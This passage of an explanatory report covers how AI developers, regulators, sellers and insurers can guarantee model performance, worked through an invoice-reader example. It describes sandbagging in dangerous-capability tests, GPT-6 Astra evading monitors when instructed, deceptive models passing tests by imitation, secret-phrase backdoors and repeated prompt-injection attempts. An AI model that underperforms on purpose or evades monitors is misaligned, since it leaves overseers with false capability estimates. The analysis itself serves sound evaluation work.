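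An upper limit on ability is also harder to guarantee than an upper limit on errors. A high score proves ability under the conditions of the test, since a model can't get 99% of invoices right unless it can read them, but a low score has several possible explanations. If a model uses its full ability on a share w of tasks, succeeds on those with probability a, and fails all the others, its score is a × w. A model with the full 90.5% ability that failed to use it on 10.5% of tasks would score 0.905 × 0.895, or 81%, the same as Kimi. Nothing suggests that Kimi did this, and the missing training data are enough to explain its score, but the score alone can't rule it out.

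Tests can miss an ability for ordinary reasons, such as poor instructions, too few tools or too few attempts. A model that breaks into a system 20% of the time succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time, and an attacker often needs only one success. If the model's weights are open, attackers can also train it further on the material that the developer left out.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5, a 2025 model, sometimes did this in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report accepts that a model could lower its score on dangerous-capability tests, either on a person's instructions or by its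 own choice. Sandbagging is difficult to catch. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and evade its monitors, the model did so undetected. These trials don't show that Astra does this unprompted, but OpenAI concedes that it would probably miss a covert attempt.

For these reasons, a test score gives a lower bound on what a model can do, while the promise requires an upper bound. A developer can at best promise a limit that holds against a stated amount of effort. Independent teams could get the weights, a fixed budget for prompts, tools and further training, and a reward for raising the score. The developer could then promise, for example, that nobody with that budget got above 85%. If a short round of training brought Kimi back to 90.5%, the limit would offer little protection, whatever the first score had been.

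### Predicting a model before building the next one

Turner's *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023) proposed that developers be allowed to proceed only if they could predict their model's outputs. A government would give them several hundred new prompts, and they would have to predict the probability of each likely next token without running the model. Their average error would have to stay within a fixed tolerance. They could use other AI systems only if they could predict those systems equally well. Turner suggested that developers might have to pass this test at regular points during training to continue.

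This is far more demanding than predicting an error rate. Suppose the invoice reader gives the right first token a probability of 97%. A developer who predicts 90% is off by 0.07 on a logarithmic scale, and one who predicts 50% is off by 0.66. Yet both could correctly predict that the model will usually get the invoice right. Turner hoped that nobody could make such precise predictions without understanding how the model works, so companies would have a commercial reason to study their models and build more predictable ones.

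Turner was open about the main drawback, which is that the test may be impossible to pass. Even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters was probably out of reach without serious effort. Critics raised other problems:

- Predictable doesn't mean safe. A developer could correctly predict that a model will cause harm, and Turner agreed that the test doesn't cover this.
- A developer could cheat by training a model to act stupid unless a prompt starts with a secret phrase. The government's prompts wouldn't contain the phrase, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests.
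- A deceptive model could imitate ordinary web text throughout the test. The developers would predict it well by predicting web text, and would learn nothing about what it does when it sees a chance to act against them.

The last objection is evaluation awareness in its strongest form, and it applies equally to the first step of the argument about guarantees. Turner partly disagreed with it, expecting precise probabilities to reveal something about a model's inner workings. Turner also suggested asking developers to predict the effect of changes made inside the model, but gave up the claim that passing would be enough to show a model is safe. In March 2024 Turner withdrew support for the whole proposal for a different reason. Turner no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later.

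Developers now have to pass a different kind of check between stages, under rules they set themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each move from research to internal use to public release, and says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. The reviews assess whether the combined safeguards are sufficient for a model's abilities and access, and don't require anyone to predict its outputs.

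One of Turner's critics preferred a worst-case guarantee, that a model will not do a specified dangerous thing even when an independent team with unrestricted access tries to make it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued in 2018 that powerful systems will need such guarantees, since one failure could do irreversible damage. An average-case guarantee tolerates a few errors because someone can correct them afterwards, but if an invoice system's one error in a million switches off the clerk's review, nobody will catch the errors that follow.

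Christiano considered three ways to get such guarantees: training against an adversary that searches for failures, formal verification, and looking inside the model to see what might set off a failure. Each has a serious weakness. The adversary may miss many failures that could occur in the world. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching finds about 25, and ten times as much computing adds only about three more. Verification needs a specification of catastrophe that nobody has written. Insight into a model may come too late or miss something.

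Christiano was nevertheless hopeful, because the guarantee can be modest. The system only has to stay well away from a class of disastrous actions, and a model may have enough spare capacity to keep a wide margin. Critics replied that this works less well for large tasks, where many small, related misjudgements can add up to a disaster even if none of them looks dangerous. They also doubted that anyone could know when an adversary had found enough failures. On either view, a record of keeping average-case guarantees is weak evidence that a system will avoid catastrophes, because it can stay within a 1% limit for years and still take a disastrous action later.

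### A test of the whole argument

A practical test would have to answer these objections together. For the invoice reader, it might go like this:

1. **Declaration.** Before the test, the developer gives an independent tester the exact system, the kinds of invoice and wording covered, the error level, the minimum answer rate and the confidence. The developer also predicts the results at several settings.
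2. **Ability check.** On a separate sample, the tester finds the best performance the model can reach, so that a later failure isn't mistaken for poor control when the task is simply too hard.
3. **Independent sampling.** The tester picks real invoices at random after the reader has processed them. For systems that work through long tasks, the sample should include tasks of realistic length, a point that OpenAI makes about its own tests.
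4. **Harmless variation.** The tester rewords requests, rescans pages and repeats runs, then scores each kind of change separately.
5. **Choice of target.** The tester asks for subtotals, totals or referrals, and picks one of the declared settings.
6. **Attack.** People and programs that the developer did not train against try to cause errors, within a stated number of attempts.
7. **Report.** The tester publishes every result, including declined invoices, failed tests and the performance of the bare model.

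A developer who makes several guarantees needs more evidence for each than for a single guarantee. If the developer makes three separate claims of at most 1% error and wants 95% confidence in all of them together, each claim needs 408 right answers in a row, instead of the 299 needed for one claim alone.

The attack stage needs its own measure, because the average rate at which a system resists attacks makes it look safer than it is against someone who keeps trying. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in one of OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts. In some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it withstands all n attempts allowed, which is the right measure here. Even then, failing to find a successful attack doesn't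 prove that none exists, and the report should give the number of attempts allowed along with the result.

At the rewording stage, a tester tries two hypothetical invoice readers, C and D, on 400 reworded requests. Their developers promise at most 10% errors with any reasonable wording. To pass at 95% confidence, a reader can make at most 29 errors.

| | Reader C | Reader D |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the original wording | 98% | 95% |
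| Right after rewording | 80% | 94% |
| Accuracy after rewording, relative to the original | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Chance of passing with 400 reworded requests | Practically zero | About 87% |

C would rank first on a benchmark with fixed wording. It is also right more often on average if fewer than about 18% of requests are reworded. A company that sends every invoice with the same instruction might reasonably choose C, with a guarantee that covers only that instruction. If the staff write their own requests, C's developer can't promise even 85% accuracy, while D's developer can promise 90%.

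D's result is good evidence that it is robust to rewording, but it doesn't yet show that D's developer can redirect it. If D keeps returning the total when the tester asks for the subtotal, it is robust to rewording but not under its developer's control.

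## Who makes binding promises about AI performance today?

A developer who promises an error rate of at most 10% and misses it may lose only some reputation. The promise is binding only if a law, a contract or an insurance policy imposes consequences for breaking it. European law will require some providers to declare how accurate their systems are, a few sellers of customer-service agents pay out if the agents' success rate is too low, and insurers sell cover against models that underperform.

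### What a declared accuracy level means

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out. The Act gives no minimum figure. Providers choose the metrics and thresholds themselves and in most cases assess their own compliance, according to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*

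The duty probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary invoice reader. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in which the Act treats stand-alone systems as high-risk. They include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not accounting. A similar system that read people's documents to decide whether they qualify for a public benefit could well be covered.

The declaration contains more elements of a performance guarantee than a benchmark score does. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy level the provider has tested and "which can be expected", and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe the input data and the system's performance for particular groups of people. The phrase "can be expected" makes the stated accuracy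 a claim about future use, but neither article requires a confidence level or a minimum number of test cases.

A buyer who sees only "99%" can't tell whether the provider found one error in 100 test cases or 100 errors in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the first result supports an upper limit of 4.7% on the error rate, and the second supports a limit of 1.2%.

The choice of metric can also mislead. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app that advertises 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate. They point out that the Commission uses "accuracy" more broadly, to mean a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, so a provider has to justify its metrics in the technical documentation.

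A provider whose system falls short risks a fine, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put at up to €15 million. Article 15 doesn't entitle the customer to any payment. The customer has its own duty to follow the instructions and monitor how the system performs.

### Standards that are still missing

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The presumption applies only once the standard is finished and the Commission has approved it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

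The standard for accuracy is at an early stage. An earlier plan covered accuracy and robustness in one part of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, but each now has its own part. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of its project on accuracy, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. That is more than nine months after CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies in charge, announced exceptional measures to speed up their AI standards. By July 2026 the two bodies had published a standard on quality management, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. That standard covers how a provider organises its work, not how many errors its system makes.

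Even the finished accuracy standard is unlikely to contain an error limit. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the draft as not specific to any sector, and a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) make this argument in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* and propose a general standard that defines the tests, with a separate profile for each sector that sets the thresholds. They also suggest that standards require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics, and that laboratories report how much results vary between runs and kinds of hardware. These two additions would bring a declared level much closer to a statistical guarantee.

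The duty doesn't apply yet, partly because the standards are late. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already need a safety assessment. Systems on the market before those dates, including new copies of them sold later, are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore keep selling an unchanged system for years without declaring its accuracy. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the language model inside a product could well count as a significant change.

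### What sellers pay for

Contracts for online software commonly promise uptime, the share of time the service is available. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. An invoice reader that answered every request promptly with the wrong amount would still meet that promise. The standard terms of the large model providers have typically not guaranteed any error rate and have left customers to check the output. This is partly reasonable, because an error rate is meaningful only for a specified task, and the provider of a general model doesn't know whether a customer will use it for invoices or for poetry.

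Companies that sell agents for a single job can more easily promise a specific success rate, and at least two do. The software company Intercom has a programme that pays $1 million if its customer-service agent, Fin, doesn't resolve at least 65% of a customer's conversations. Intercom also has a separate, similarly named refund offer, which its *Fin Guarantee* terms limit to what the customer spent on Fin. A rival, Fini (2025), lets customers cancel and owe nothing for the first 90 days if it misses its benchmarks.

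| Offer | What triggers it | Payment | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, success programme | Resolution rate below 65% | $1 million | Over 250,000 conversations a month |
| Fin, satisfaction refund | Customer isn't satisfied | Spending on Fin, up to $1 million | New customer, at least 250 paid conversations, request within 90 days |
| Fini, refund | Missed benchmarks | No charge for the first 90 days | Over a million tickets a year, at least 100,000 handled by the agent in the 90 days |

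Only the first and third are promises about performance. The satisfaction refund requires no evidence that anything went wrong, so it doesn't commit Intercom to any success rate.

The volume conditions protect the sellers from bad luck. Suppose an agent's true resolution rate is 67% and the conversations are independent. The observed rate has a 25% chance of falling below 65% in a sample of 250, and practically no chance in a sample of 250,000. A larger sample does not remove the risk that a customer's conversations are harder than the seller expected.

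None of these promises is about correctness itself. If a conversation counts as resolved whenever the person doesn't ask for more help, a confident wrong answer can count as a success. The target can also be unclear. Fini gives its resolution target as 80% in one place and 90% in another, so a buyer would want the contract to specify which applies. Fini also targets response times under 30 seconds and higher customer satisfaction than human agents achieve.

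A refund also tends to be much smaller than the damage. If the invoice reader costs 10 cents per invoice and each wrong amount costs €50 to correct, errors in 3% of a month's 10,000 invoices cost the company €15,000. A full refund for that month would be €1,000.

A seller can promise a large payment without being very sure of its product. If each customer who signs up because of a $1 million promise brings in $100,000 of profit, the seller breaks even when the product misses the target for one customer in ten. The offer is evidence that the seller expects to miss less often than that, but not that it is 95% confident of meeting the target.

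### How performance insurance works

A small seller may not be able to afford such payments, and a customer may doubt that it would ever make them. An insurer can take over the risk. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, sold its first policy on an AI model in 2018 and calls its range of products aiSure. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* and press reports on a related policy suggest the following sequence:

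1. The insurer examines how the seller built the model and looks for risks such as unrepresentative training data, drift and poor monitoring.
2. It uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform in future. The model's quality and stability determine the premium.
3. The seller guarantees its customer a level of performance, and the policy uses that level as its trigger.
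4. If the system misses the level, the insurer compensates the customer. Nobody has to establish legal liability first.

The insurer Mosaic, together with Munich Re, offers up to €15 million of this kind of cover. Its head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold is set individually for each risk, based on the specific AI model and its seller's guarantee. According to the newspaper's article *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*, the triggers are largely automatic, so a measured error rate can settle a claim without a dispute about who was at fault.

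Companies can also insure models they use themselves. In one of Munich Re's examples, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. This guarantee compares the model with a human instead of setting a fixed error rate, so someone has to judge what the valuer would have done.

An insured guarantee can sound stronger than any test could support. The podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a 100% accuracy guarantee for a system that finds faults in solar panels, and a 99.9% guarantee for one that detects card fraud. Under the 100% guarantee, the insurer pays from the first error onwards. The insurer could offer the same terms on a mediocre system by charging a higher premium. If insurers published their premiums, those would therefore be better evidence of a system's quality than the guarantee is.

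### What the invoice reader would cost to insure

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay €100 for every wrong amount beyond the first 100 in a month of 10,000 invoices. The policy covers errors above a 1% rate. The seller tested the invoice reader on 1,000 invoices and found 10 errors, so the best estimate of the error rate is also 1%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.69%.

| True error rate | Expected errors | Expected errors beyond 100 | Expected payout per month |
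|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | About 4 | About €400 |
| 1.69% | 169 | 69 | €6,900 |

The expected excess is above zero even at a true rate of 1%, because the reader makes more than 100 errors in some months by chance, and the insurer gets nothing back in the months when the reader makes fewer. The loss in the second row is a larger problem. If the true rate were 1.69%, an insurer that trusted the estimate and charged €600 would lose €6,300 a month on average. The insurer needs the upper bound to know how much it could lose on the policy.

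More testing can make the policy cheaper. If the seller had found 100 errors in 10,000 test invoices, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.18%, and the expected payout at that rate would be about €1,800. Scoring the additional 9,000 invoices would take a clerk about 75 hours at 30 seconds each. If the insurer bases its price on the upper bound, the extra testing could save the seller about €5,000 a month.

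A policy that pays a fixed sum is even more sensitive to where the trigger is set. If it pays €50,000 whenever the reader makes more than 100 errors in a month, a reader with a true error rate of exactly 1%, which meets the guarantee, triggers a payment in 47% of months. Raising the trigger to 118 errors cuts this to about 4%.

All these figures assume no distribution shift. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), in slides for reinsurance specialists, lists such shift among the risks of insuring AI performance.

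### When every customer claims at once

Insurance works because most customers don't have a claim in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 2% chance a year of a failure that costs €100,000. It expects to pay €200,000 a year and keeps €1 million in reserve.

If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten claims in a year is less than one in 100,000, so the reserve is almost certainly enough. Now suppose all 100 companies use invoice readers built on the same language model, and the readers fail only when that model gets a faulty update. The expected payout is still €200,000 a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 98% of years and owes €10 million, ten times its reserve, in the other 2%.

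Munich Re describes its cover as suited to frequent, small losses. A fault in a shared model causes many small losses at once, which add up to one large loss. An attack can do the same, because a line of text that makes one AI document reader return ten times the amount due will probably work on every reader that uses the same model.

Testing each customer's reader separately would not reveal this risk, since all 100 readers could pass their tests in January and fail together in June. A loss of this kind has already happened in housing. Data Science Conversations cites AI valuation systems that lost more than $300 million because they failed to adjust when the market fell. A falling market affects many houses at once, so the errors all went in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

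An insurer doesn't spread its risk by selling more policies if the new customers depend on the same model. It could instead cap its total cover for each underlying model, but it would need to know which model every seller uses and when a seller switches.
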